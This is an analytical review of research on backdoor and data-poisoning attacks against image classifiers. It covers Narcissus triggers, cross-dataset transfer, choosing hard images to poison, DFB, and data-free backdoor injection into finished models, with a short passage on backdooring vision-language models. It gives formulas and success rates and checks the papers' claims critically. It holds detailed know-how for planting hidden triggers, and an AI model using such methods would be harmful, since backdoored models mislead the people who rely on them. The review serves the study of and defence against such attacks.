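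Paintings were almost as useful as photographs for training the generator. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 changed 98.97% of the predictions of VGG-19, a deeper version of the same design, while one trained on ImageNet changed 99.44%. Against the less similar ResNet-152, the figures were 47.90% and 52.64%. The success rate of about 99% in the paper's abstract comes from tests of this kind, in which the generator's training pictures came from a different dataset, but the classifier that guided it was trained on ImageNet, as were the classifiers it attacked.

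In a harder test, the researchers replaced that classifier with CheXNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table gives the share of ImageNet predictions that changed at 10/255.

| What the generator practised on | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
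| No generator, random noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |

Perturbations made with both a medical classifier and medical pictures did little better than noise against two of the three victims. The classifier, CheXNet, helped least against DenseNet-121, which has the same architecture, so a shared design did not make up for different training. CheXNet is also less unrelated to ImageNet than its medical task suggests, because its developers started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues give much higher rates in their conclusion, about 88% and 72%, but those are for a budget of 32/255, at which noise alone changes 40% to 61% of the predictions.

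A backdoor trigger has to lead to one particular class. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed a single pattern, again within 10/255, that sends most images to a chosen class. In place of ImageNet, they used proxy pictures from two object-detection datasets, MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, and from Places365, a collection of scenes. Against GoogleNet, averaged over eight target classes, the patterns made with proxy pictures sent between 58.9% and 60.0% of test images to the target, compared with 59.9% for those made with ImageNet.

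Their explanation is that images act like noise added to the pattern. They compared all the class scores a network gives to an image alone, the pattern alone, and the two added together. The scores for the sum closely followed those for the pattern and barely correlated with those for the image. If the images are only a background that the pattern has to overpower, it makes sense that one set of photographs works as well as another. The background does seem to need some of the variety of real photographs, since blank white images and random noise gave weaker patterns.

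All those patterns, however, were made using the network under attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested "sea lion" patterns on other networks, at most 1.63% of images were classified as sea lions, except between VGG-16 and VGG-19, where the rates were 13.69% and 44.53%. On networks from other families, the patterns still changed between 35% and 60% of predictions, but rarely to the chosen class.

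The two experiments suggest that an attacker loses little by replacing the pictures but much more by replacing the classifier. Narcissus replaces the classifier with a surrogate that wasn't trained on most of the victim's data. Shared features can explain why its trigger has some effect on the victim's model, but the 2020 evidence suggests they would hardly be enough to make it output "bird" nearly every time, so the poisoned images must account for the rest of the effect.

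### Recent attempts to cross datasets

Newer methods steer unfamiliar models much better. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed targeted universal patterns with CLIP, a public model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. The attacker needs the names of the victim's classes and a public dataset, but none of the victim's pictures. The method uses the change that the pattern causes in CLIP's internal description of each public picture, rather than the description itself. If all the public pictures have a bluish tint, for example, the tint affects the descriptions both with and without the pattern, so it largely cancels out.

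With Tiny ImageNet as the public data, the patterns caused models to classify an average of 96.51% of CIFAR-10 test images as the target class at 32/255, without any poisoning. At 16/255 the rate was 71.1%. Against ImageNet models it averaged about 70% at 32/255. A 32/255 pattern is a third weaker than the tripled Narcissus trigger, so a trigger can evidently have a large effect before any poisoning when the surrogate is good enough.

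CLIP, though, was trained on about two billion captioned pictures, which must include many ships and birds, so it can hardly count as unrelated to CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also tested three older attacks on ImageNet, which reached 40.6%, 65.3% and 66.9% with a surrogate trained on ImageNet but only 9.4%, 11.2% and 28.2% with CLIP. They conclude that the older attacks transfer only between models trained on the same dataset. That may be right, but CLIP also differs in architecture and type of training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from the change of data.

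Untargeted attacks have also improved. *NAT* (2025) describes a generator tested on models for three sets of closely related classes, including bird species and types of aircraft, none of which it had trained on. It reduced the models' average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9%, whereas the 2019 method of Naseer and colleagues reduced it only to 70.7%. The weak transfer in the early experiments was therefore partly due to the methods used. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a different method, which chooses among many surrogate models at each step of the search so that the pattern does not depend on the quirks of any one.

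An older architecture can be a better surrogate than the most advanced one, which Zeng and colleagues recommend. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), the older VGG-19 gave the best results against CIFAR models, apparently because the victims had a similar design. For photographs of house numbers, the best surrogate was one sensitive to overall shape. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, treats transfer across models, datasets and domains as separate problems. It calls transfer across domains the hardest because both the task and the meaning of the images change.

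### Does the trigger point inwards?

According to the inward-pointing argument, a Narcissus trigger should transfer between models more easily than an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A CIFAR-10 bird photographed against the sky may lie close to a model's boundary between birds and aeroplanes, so a small change can push it across. The same change may have no effect on a model whose boundary lies elsewhere, and an attacker cannot find it using a surrogate trained without aeroplanes. The Narcissus search instead moves bird pictures towards where they cluster, and by this argument that direction should be similar in two models even if their boundaries differ.

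The objective that Narcissus minimises supports this only in part. In a linear classifier, the change that lowers the cross-entropy loss fastest for a picture with target label t points along

w_t − Σ_k p_k w_k

where w_k is the list of weights for class k, p_k is the probability the model gives that class, and the sum runs over all classes. The other classes are right there in the formula. If a surrogate mistakes birds mostly for dogs, the search moves away from dogs, and if it mistakes them mostly for aeroplanes, it moves away from aeroplanes.

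The argument probably still holds because of averaging. Over thousands of bird pictures and 200 public categories, the direction becomes something like "bird minus a mixture of everything else", and one broad mixture of everyday objects may resemble another. If so, public datasets with many varied classes should produce better triggers than narrow ones. An experiment that changed only the number of public classes would test this.

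The published results do not settle which explanation is right. Zeng and colleagues cite the trigger's success across nine pairings of architectures, but shared features would predict that too. The attack also mostly succeeded when they did not train the surrogate on birds. That surrogate had never learned how bird pictures cluster, although the trigger search did use bird pictures, so this result fits the shared-features account somewhat better than the inward-pointing one.

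### Directions in which photographs hardly vary

A trigger can also work because it is easy to learn, whether or not the victim responds to it beforehand. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analysed which triggers have this property. In their setting, the attacker picks a share ρ of the training data, adds the same trigger η to each example and relabels it as the target class. Their upper bounds on the poisoned model's error, for clean and triggered inputs alike, depend on the quantity

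h(r) = P( |(X − m) · η| ≥ r‖η‖ ), at r = ‖η‖/4

Here X is a clean example, m is the average of its class and ‖η‖ is the length of the trigger. h is the chance that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. If h is close to zero, triggered images fall in a region with almost no clean data, and the model can give that region any label without getting clean images wrong.

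Wang and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. Even then, the square of the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. Photographs come fairly close to this case because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so many fine patterns almost never occur naturally.

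A third reason for transfer may be that neighbouring pixels are similar in pictures of birds, faces and traffic signs alike, so an attacker can learn from almost any photographs which patterns would be rare in the victim's images. Yang and colleagues base their Checkerboard trigger on this principle. Unpoisoned models assign images with the trigger to the target class at most 5.2% of the time, so the victim's model must learn nearly all of its response to the trigger from the poisoned data.

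The theory is in tension with the inward-pointing argument. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues placed two classes six units apart on a horizontal line, with a variance of 3 along the line and 0.5 across it, and poisoned 20% of 100 training points. The backdoor worked best when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the classes, whereas an inward-pointing trigger would run along it. But the right angle was also the direction of least variance, where a trigger of length 3 spans 4.2 standard deviations rather than 1.7, so the simulation cannot show whether the angle itself helped.

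The two accounts may describe different parts of the same trigger. The Narcissus search optimizes for evidence of the target class, but the resulting trigger also contains a lot of fine-grained noise, which is rare in photographs. When Zeng and colleagues allowed only smooth patterns, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 90.30% with 0.8% of the training set poisoned. This was slightly worse than the ordinary trigger, even with 16 times as many poisoned images. The result is consistent with fine detail making the trigger easier to learn, though Zeng and colleagues did not design the comparison to test that.

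The theorems do not guarantee that Narcissus will work. They assume that the attacker relabels the poisoned images, so the trigger appears with content from every class during training, whereas a clean-label attacker can add it only to images of birds. The bound on the backdoor's error also includes the model's ordinary learning error divided by the poison rate ρ. At a rate of 0.05%, this multiplies the learning error by 2,000, which makes the bound nearly uninformative. Wang and colleagues leave very small poison rates to future work.

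### Where transfer should fail

All of these explanations depend on the victim's images and training resembling the attacker's in some way. The trigger should therefore transfer less well when the public images differ in texture from the victim's and the surrogate has learned a different task, as the chest X-ray results suggest. It should also transfer less well if the victim shrinks, blurs or heavily compresses images before training, because that removes the fine detail the trigger may rely on.

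Models trained to ignore small changes are another likely exception. Adversarial training does this by training a model on images altered to mislead it. As Naseer and colleagues trained their generator for longer, its pictures became better at fooling an ordinary network and worse at fooling an adversarially trained version of it. They conclude that the two networks rely on different features. If so, an ordinary surrogate would be a poor guide to an adversarially trained victim.

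A pattern is less likely to produce the intended label when the dataset has many similar classes. The patterns of Xu and colleagues made "hen" the top prediction of ImageNet models about 70% of the time, but put it among the top five about 95% of the time. ImageNet also has classes for cocks and partridges, and a model may assign a pattern that indicates roughly the right kind of bird to one of those. Poisoning can probably correct these errors, since the victim model trains on the trigger with the exact label. That would help explain why Narcissus did so well on faces, where all the classes look alike.

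Attacks can be hard to transfer between datasets outside image classification too. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of an earlier attack on a model that suggests names for pieces of code fell from 76.5% to between 63% and 66% because the surrogate had learned from a different collection of programs.

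## Choosing which images to poison with the help of unrelated data

Narcissus uses unrelated images to design a trigger, which the attacker then adds to randomly chosen pictures of the target class. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen and colleagues instead use unrelated images to choose which pictures to poison. The trigger can be any existing one, even a plain patch. The attacker is again a single contributor with pictures of one class. The method ranks these pictures by how hard they are to recognise as members of their class, and the attacker poisons the hardest ones.

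### Why hard images make better poison

In a clean-label attack, both the trigger and the picture's own content predict the label, so the model learns little from the trigger when the content is enough by itself. Suppose a half-trained model gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99 for a clear side view and 0.40 for a dark picture in which a hangar hides half of the plane. The push towards the label is one minus that probability, or 0.01 for the first picture and 0.60 for the second, so a patch on the dark picture gets 60 times as much. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with two stop signs, one that a model can recognise without the trigger and one for which it has to rely on the trigger.

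Dirty-label attacks have this advantage automatically, because a wrong label makes any image hard for the model to learn. An attacker who cannot change labels can come closest to this effect by choosing images that look unusual for their class.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the premise with access to the full CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a model on it and ranked the pictures of one class by difficulty, measured as the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They then poisoned a tenth of the class, choosing the easiest pictures in one run, the hardest in another and pictures of intermediate difficulty in two more. The trigger was SIG, a faint pattern of waves across the whole image. The ASR rose with the difficulty of the pictures.

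Other researchers had already ranked images by difficulty, but with surrogates trained on all of the victim's classes. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared several such rankings by adding a patch to 500 CIFAR-10 images. The ASR was 37.24% with random images, 52.71% with the images on which the surrogate had the highest loss, and 71.74% with the images that the surrogate most often "forgot", that is, classified correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. Their own ranking, which also favours images that the surrogate confuses with many different classes, reached 82.13%. A single contributor cannot compute any of these rankings in this form, because they depend on the other classes.

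### Ranking with an unrelated dataset

Nguyen and colleagues fill the gap with out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The attacker merges a public dataset with the target-class pictures, trains a surrogate model on the mixture and ranks the target-class pictures by their loss. If a picture is hard for the surrogate to classify correctly, the attacker assumes that it will be hard for the victim's model too. In one example, the target-class pictures show a 120 km/h speed limit sign, and the public photographs show tench (a fish), cassette players, churches and garbage trucks.

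The method has two variants. The multi-class variant keeps the public dataset's labels, so a surrogate trained on Tiny ImageNet's 200 categories plus the target class has 201 output classes. The single-class variant merges all the public images into one class, "other", so the surrogate only distinguishes images in the target class from the rest.

Merging the public pictures into one "other" class creates an imbalance. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training pictures, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000, so a surrogate that always predicted "other" would be right about 95% of the time without learning anything about the target class. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use only as many public pictures as there are target pictures, spread evenly over the public categories. For a CIFAR-10 class, that means about 25 pictures from each of 200 categories. The multi-class variant needs this correction less,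 since each Tiny ImageNet category has only 500 pictures.

In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggest why the single-class variant might rank pictures better. A surrogate trained to distinguish tench from churches learns some differences that are irrelevant to the target class, whereas a two-class surrogate can focus on what distinguishes the target class.

Neither variant trains the surrogate on the victim's other classes, so the surrogate cannot identify which birds a model might mistake for aeroplanes. It can only detect pictures that are hard for more general reasons, such as poor light, an unusual angle or a cluttered background. The method works to the extent that these pictures are also hard for the victim's model.

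### Ranking with a pre-trained network

The attacker can also download a pretrained network instead of training a surrogate. *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class*, a 2023 workshop version of the work, describes only this approach. Nguyen and colleagues present the OOD method as an attempt to improve on the pretrained approach by using more information.

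The pre-trained network serves as a feature extractor g, which turns each picture x into a list of numbers z = g(x). Pictures with similar content should have lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two pictures is

d(x_i, x_j) = 1 − (z_i · z_j) / (‖z_i‖ ‖z_j‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score of a picture is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours x_1, …, x_k within the target class:

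s(x) = (1/k) Σ_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)

Suppose each picture's features are just two numbers, so that the picture can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. The arrows for three ordinary aeroplanes point at 0°, 10° and 20°, and the arrow for an odd one points at 60°. With k = 2, the middle aeroplane's two nearest neighbours are each 10° away, so its score is about 0.015. The other two ordinary aeroplanes score about 0.038. The odd one's nearest neighbours are 40° and 50° away, at distances of 0.234 and 0.357, so its score is about 0.296, and the attacker would poison it first.

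This score measures how unusual a picture is, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to classify. A bright red aeroplane in a class of grey ones, for example, is unusual but can still be easy to classify. For one CIFAR-10 class, the score had a correlation of 0.504 with the difficulty measure from the full-data experiment.

The approach needs no extra dataset, but it still relies on unrelated images because the downloaded network learned its features from them. The networks in the main experiments were trained on ImageNet, some with its labels (supervised) and some without (self-supervised). The attacker benefits from more than a million public images without collecting them or paying for the training.

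### Results on everyday objects

In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the target class and attacked two networks, ResNet18 and VGG19. They used three triggers: SIG, the BadNets patch and Blended, which here mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the image. These combinations give 18 comparisons between a ranking and random choice for each dataset. The first column of figures below covers one of these, the BadNets patch on 10% of the target class with ResNet18 as the victim. The average gains are in percentage points over all 18.

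| How the attacker chooses images | ASR on CIFAR-10, BadNets, 10% of class | Average gain over random choice, CIFAR-10 | Average gain, traffic signs | Traffic-sign results below random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.01% | – | – | – |
| Multi-class OOD | 81.27% | +18.5 | −1.3 | 10 of 18 |
| Single-class OOD | 80.75% | +19.3 | +3.7 | 0 of 18 |
| Self-supervised features | 91.68% | +21.2 | +5.9 | 0 of 18 |
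| Supervised features | 92.14% | +22.7 | +5.3 | 0 of 18 |

On CIFAR-10, every ranking beat random choice in every comparison, and the victim's accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The two OOD variants were about equally good, though the single-class variant was ahead in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Selection helped most when the attacker poisoned few images. For SIG on ResNet18, ranking by self-supervised features raised the attack's success rate by 26 points at the lowest poison rate but only 8 at the highest, where random choice already succeeded 78% of the time.

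On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained approach was better than the OOD approach on average but not in every case, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it was consistently better. For example, with the SIG trigger on 5% of the class and VGG19 as the victim, single-class OOD reached 57.24%, while the two kinds of pre-trained features reached 46.65% and 47.89%.

With 10% of the class poisoned, using unrelated data in place of CIFAR-10's other nine classes lowered the ASR surprisingly little, by at most about six percentage points. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the images by the loss of a model trained on all of CIFAR-10, a method that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2023. This method reached an ASR of 87.62% for BadNets, 58.20% for Blended and 80.76% for SIG, while multi-class OOD reached 81.27%, 56.89% and 80.76%.

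The same comparison contains a mistake that favours the pre-trained approach. It lists 66.45% for Blended with self-supervised features, but the main results give that figure for 20% of the class. At 10%, the ASR was 52.90%, below the full-data ranking's 58.20%. The pre-trained approach was therefore better with BadNets, worse with Blended and about equal with SIG. These results do not support the conclusion that full access to the data brings no advantage.

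The full-data ranking also did much better here than the equivalent loss ranking for Wu and colleagues, who raised the ASR of a patch only from 37% to 53% with the same number of poisoned images. An attacker's gain from selection seems to depend a lot on the exact patch and the training procedure.

The choice of pre-trained network mattered less. Nguyen and colleagues tried six image-only networks with the BadNets patch, and all of them gave an ASR between 84% and 94%. CLIP did worse when they used it in the same way, at 75.99%. They suspect that its training on captions makes it miss subtle visual details.

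### Traffic signs and faces

On the stricter test, the traffic signs of GTSRB, Nguyen and colleagues also report "consistent improvements" over random choice. Their results support this for three of the four rankings, but multi-class OOD did worse than random choice in 10 of the 18 comparisons, seven of which were attacks on VGG19. In the worst case, with Blended on 5% of the class, using unrelated data to choose images lowered the ASR from 24.89% to 16.58%.

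Even the successful rankings raised the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly on traffic signs. With the BadNets patch on 10% of the class and ResNet18 as the victim, the ASR was 5.80% for random choice, 5.84% and 6.18% for the OOD variants, and 8.47% and 10.91% for the pre-trained features. At the highest of these rates, the backdoor still fails about nine times out of ten, which makes it useless to an attacker.

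Gains of a few points are also hard to separate from chance, since the main results include no measure of spread. Two side experiments on CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of it. In one, the attacker chose images at random from a fifth, half or all of the target class. These versions should work about equally well, but their ASRs were 45.27%, 43.37% and 50.28%. In the other, Nguyen and colleagues computed the neighbour score with k = 5,000 and k = 10,000. The class has only 5,000 pictures, so both settings should produce the same ranking, yet the ASRs differed by 2.6 points. On this evidence, a single difference of less than about seven points means little. Three rankings beat random choice in all 18 traffic-sign comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the comparisons are not independent. Each ranking is the same whatever the trigger, and the top 5% of pictures are also part of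 the top 10% and the top 20%, so one lucky or unlucky ranking could affect all 18 results.

There are at least two possible reasons for the weak results. A surrogate can tell a traffic sign from a tench or a church by outline alone, without learning the features that distinguish one speed limit from another, so its losses may be a poor guide to which signs are hard for the victim's model. But this should hurt the single-class variant just as much, and that variant did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Alternatively, the dataset may contain few hard pictures, since the ResNet18 models classified about 99% of clean signs correctly. The small gains from pre-trained features fit this explanation. A ranking based on all 43 sign classes would help decide between the two, but Nguyen and colleagues ran the full-data comparison only on CIFAR-10.

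The main results also probably overstate how well the multi-class variant works. According to the description of the experiment, the surrogate distinguished 201 classes, but the SIG figures are identical to those from a later experiment in which the surrogate used only ten public categories. With all 200 categories, the ASR was lower in 8 of 12 comparisons. It fell slightly below random choice on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned 20% of the class, and on traffic signs with VGG19 as the victim it was 24.32%, compared with 36.52% for random choice. The single-class variant performed about equally well with ten categories and with 200. More variety in the unrelated data did not help either variant, so an attacker using this method has no reason to seek out a large public dataset.

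Face recognition is the task that best fits the single contributor. Nguyen and colleagues used SIG against a model for 50 public figures and poisoned half of the 322 training pictures of Lindsay Lohan. The ASR was 29.31% with pictures selected at random, 48.27% with single-class OOD, 40.37% with supervised features and 62.09% with self-supervised features. They attribute the smaller gains to the difference between faces and the everyday objects in ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. An attacker would more naturally train the surrogate on other people's faces, as Zeng and colleagues did for Narcissus. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such an experiment, so their results do not show how much better the OOD method works when the public images are related to the task.

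An attacker may also have only some of the images in a class. When the attacker could see a fifth of a CIFAR-10 class and poisoned 5% of the class with SIG, choosing images by self-supervised features raised the attack success rate from 45.27% to 68.92%. The rate was 76.35% when the attacker could choose from the whole class.

### Adding selection to Narcissus

Selection does not depend on the trigger, so an attacker can combine it with a trigger designed on unrelated images. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran Narcissus with 25 CIFAR-10 images. They used self-supervised features to choose the images, so the unrelated dataset contributed only to the trigger. The attack success rate was 89.65% with hard images, 56.16% with random images and 13.06% with easy ones.

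The choice of images still matters for Narcissus, even though its trigger already counts as evidence for the target class. That evidence is redundant on an easy image, which the model classifies confidently without it. On a hard image, the trigger supplies evidence that the content lacks, so the model can lower its loss considerably by learning to rely on it.

On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was 1.88% with easy images, 90.40% with random ones and 95.78% with hard ones. Choosing hard images added only about five points there because random images already worked so well. With easy images, the attack failed almost completely on both datasets, so an attacker who had only typical pictures of a class would be at a serious disadvantage.

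An attacker with more information can reduce the number of poisoned images much further. Wu and colleagues combined Narcissus with their own ranking and reached an ASR of 96.12% on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned images, but that ranking requires the victim's full training set. An attacker can also skip selection if the trigger is strong enough. Yang and colleagues' Checkerboard attack reached 95.72% with 20 images drawn at random from the target class.

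### When typical images work better

Hard or unusual images are not the best choice for every backdoor attack. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses public pre-trained networks to choose images, but it assumes a much more powerful attacker, who has the victim's whole training set and can change labels. This attacker adds the trigger to images from the other classes and relabels them as the target class.

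Their method groups the features of all eligible pictures into clusters, one for each picture to be poisoned, and selects the picture closest to the centre of each cluster. This gives typical pictures of many different kinds. With the BadNets patch on 20 CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was 98.32%, compared with 81.22% for random choice. A variant designed to keep every picture close to a selected one, which therefore tends to pick isolated pictures, reached only about 51%.

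The difference in labels can explain why the two methods favour opposite kinds of pictures. A truck labelled "bird" is already as hard as it can be, so the attacker gains nothing by looking for a strange truck. The attacker benefits more from pairing the trigger with the full range of content it will later have to override, which typical pictures from many clusters provide. In a clean-label attack, all the poisoned pictures come from the target class and most are easy, so the attacker benefits from choosing hard ones. The researchers describe clean-label selection as a separate problem and leave it to future work.

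## Replacing the victim's data and supplying the trigger from unrelated images

Narcissus and the selection methods of Nguyen and colleagues both start from target-class images that the victim will train on. Other attacks use outside images to replace those images, to plant a backdoor in a model someone else has already trained, or to supply visible content for the poisoned image. How closely the outside images must resemble the victim's depends on how the attack uses them, and in some of these attacks the resemblance hardly matters.

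### An attack that starts from the name of a class

*DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a clean-label attack by someone who knows only one of the classes the victim's classifier will recognise, such as frogs. The attacker can contribute pictures but has seen none of the training data, so they collect frog pictures from the Internet or take their own.

The attacker sorts a public dataset into two classes, "frog" and "everything else", and trains two networks on it. One is an ordinary classifier that separates the two classes, which Ma and colleagues call a decoder. The other, the encoder, takes a frog picture and returns a faint pattern of the same size. Its training favours patterns that make the decoder mistake the frog for something else. In the notation used above for Narcissus, the encoder E learns to reduce

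Σ_{x ∈ P_t} L( f_dec(x + E(x)), not t )

where P_t is the set of public pictures that show the target concept, f_dec is the decoder and "not t" is the label for everything else.

Narcissus uses a pattern that raises a classifier's confidence in the correct label, while DFB uses one that lowers it. If a classifier gives a frog picture a "frog" probability of 0.90, Narcissus might raise it to 0.99 and DFB might lower it to 0.10. When the victim's model trains on the DFB picture with the label "frog", the push towards the label is 0.90, compared with 0.01 for the Narcissus picture, and the pattern is the easiest feature to learn from. The Label-Consistent attack also makes its pictures harder to recognise, but it needs a separate patch as the trigger, whereas DFB uses the same pattern for both.

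The erasure carries over to models the attacker has never seen. Ma and colleagues added their fixed pattern to training pictures and measured the loss of a classifier trained on the victim's clean data. For CIFAR-10 frogs, the loss rose from 0.0009 to 0.84, meaning the "frog" probability fell from 0.999 to about 0.43. For Tiny ImageNet frogs, the loss rose from 0.006 to 5.28, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.005. A BadNets patch or a blended image left the loss below 0.06 on both datasets.

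Opposite patterns can both work. A theorem cited in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* favours erasure, since its upper limit on the backdoor's error is lower when the trigger reduces a clean model's confidence in the target class. Yet in that paper's tests on ordinary photographs, Narcissus, which uses the opposite pattern, had the highest average success rate of the six older attacks. The two patterns probably help at different times. An erasing pattern helps during training, although it initially lowers the model's confidence in "frog", while a Narcissus pattern raises that confidence from the start.

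DFB has two variants. One takes the most effective pattern that the encoder produced for the public images and adds it to every poisoned image. The other runs the encoder on each poisoned image, so each gets its own pattern.

| Victim's data | Public data | Poisoned images | DFB, fixed pattern | DFB, one pattern per image | Label-Consistent | BadNets with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
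| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 50 of 50,000 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 16.3% | 93.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 of 100,000 | 77.8% | 76.8% | 0.83% | 1.4% |
| TSRD, 58 kinds of traffic sign | GTSRB | 20 of 4,173 | 73.4% | 70.8% | 2.4% | 41.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. The comparison omits Narcissus, the closest competing attack, which had done nearly as well on CIFAR-10 with half as many images. Ma and colleagues also strengthen the trigger at test time and do not appear to say by how much, so their success rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks. The poison rate for CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, since they give it as 0.1% in one place and 0.05% in another, though 50 images out of 50,000 is 0.1%.

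### Does DFB really need no training data?

Ma and colleagues describe the variant with one pattern per image as taking training images as its input. This is consistent with the claim if those images are the ones the attacker contributes. But then the attacker has pictures of the target class that the victim will train on, which is what Ma and colleagues object to in Narcissus.

The fixed pattern avoids the problem when the trigger is computed, but not when the trigger is added to images. The experiments appear to add it to pictures already in the victim's dataset. An attacker without access to that dataset would have to use frog pictures from elsewhere, which might differ from the victim's in resolution, lighting or style. Testing the claim properly would require an experiment with such pictures, and none is reported.

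The public dataset cannot be unrelated either, because it must contain frogs for the decoder to learn what a frog looks like. Ma and colleagues state that the public datasets and the victim's have no classes in common, but they list "tree frog" and "frog" as the target classes for the first two experiments, and both datasets contain frogs. In the traffic-sign experiment, the target is a 30 km/h speed limit, which is also one of the German signs in GTSRB. Their statement can be true only if it refers to individual pictures or to the exact label names. For the target class, DFB resembles the Label-Consistent side experiment on CINIC-10, in which the attacker used the same classes from another source.

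In one ablation, Ma and colleagues tested the attack without a shared concept by using triggers made with Tiny ImageNet to poison traffic signs, and it had no significant effect. Patterns that erase Tiny ImageNet objects evidently do not erase traffic signs. Another ablation is harder to reconcile with the theory, because they report that the success rate fell as the decoder's accuracy on the altered pictures fell. Lower accuracy means more thorough erasure, which should have helped the attack. This may be a wording error, since they also found that the least disruptive patterns worked worse, as the theory predicts.

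DFB therefore replaces the victim's images of the target class. An attacker can easily find pictures of frogs and speed limit signs online, but a private person's name alone would be of little use for finding pictures of their face.

### Substitute images for tampering with a finished model

*A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) considers a different attacker, who has the victim's finished model but none of its data. The paper's example is an insider at a website that distributes models. The insider takes a face-recognition model that a developer has uploaded, adds a backdoor and puts the altered version back for others to download. The attack uses plenty of data, but it is "data-free" in the sense used in research on transferring knowledge between models, where the term means having no access to the original training or test data.

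The obvious way to add a backdoor is to continue training the model on pictures with a trigger and the target label. If the pictures have nothing to do with the model's task, though, the model soon forgets the task. Lv and colleagues prevent this by making the original model serve as a reference for the altered one. They minimise

Σ_x D( f′(x), f(x) ) + λ Σ_x L( f′(x̃), t )

Here f is the original model, f′ is the copy being altered, x is a substitute picture and x̃ is a substitute picture with the trigger. D measures the difference between the two models' logits, the raw class scores that a model turns into probabilities. The second sum trains the backdoor, and λ sets its weight.

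Suppose the model recognises a thousand kinds of object and the substitute pictures are faces. The model has no class for faces, but it still produces a thousand scores for each one, perhaps 4.1 for "wig", 3.2 for "sunglasses" and −2.0 for "truck". These scores record how the model responds to the picture, even though none of them is a correct answer, and the altered copy has to reproduce them. Matching the scores for thousands of faces keeps the copy's parameters from changing much, so the copy still recognises trucks even though the attacker never uses a picture of one.

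Balancing the two goals with a fixed λ reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.70 percentage points. Lv and colleagues limited the loss to about one point by measuring progress on both goals with substitute images after each round and giving more weight to whichever was behind.

| Model's task | Substitute pictures | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects (ViT) | CelebA faces | 80.56% → 80.22% | 100.00% |
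| ImageNet objects (VGG16) | CelebA faces | 70.52% → 70.16% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | 98.08% → 96.10% | 94.46% |
| VGGFace faces | LFW, another set of faces | 79.08% → 77.22% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 without the shared classes | 90.38% → 89.37% | 99.71% |

These results depend little on what the substitute pictures show. For the two ImageNet models, Lv and colleagues compared real ImageNet pictures, faces, and collages of four faces. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time with all three, and each model's accuracy varied by no more than 0.8 points. (The accuracies in the two ImageNet rows above match the collages, not the plain faces, so the main results seem to mix two experiments. With plain faces, accuracy was 79.74% and 69.87%.) Unlike the pictures used to train a Narcissus surrogate, these only have to produce responses in a model the attacker already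 has, and almost any varied collection can do that.

The attacker does not need many images either. Lv and colleagues removed images that resembled others in both their pixels and the scores they produced. Discarding 98% of the faces shortened the attack on the ViT model from about 72 hours to just over one hour, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

This is not dataset poisoning, because the attacker chooses the loss, which parameters to change and when to stop training. The loss term that preserves normal behaviour also requires the original model's outputs, which someone who only contributes images cannot add to a victim's training program. When Lv and colleagues dropped that term and trained the ImageNet models on the poisoned faces, as in BadNets, the backdoor worked almost perfectly but accuracy fell to 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among a thousand classes. The victim never sees the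 substitute images, so the risk lies in the downloaded model, and checking a training set would not reveal the attack.

*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) extends the approach to vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. About 3,000 image-text pairs from outside the original training data were enough to implant the backdoor. The training loss has one term that preserves normal answers and another that keeps the rest of a description coherent when the trigger appears, because an incoherent caption would reveal the backdoor.

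### A cartoon as the trigger

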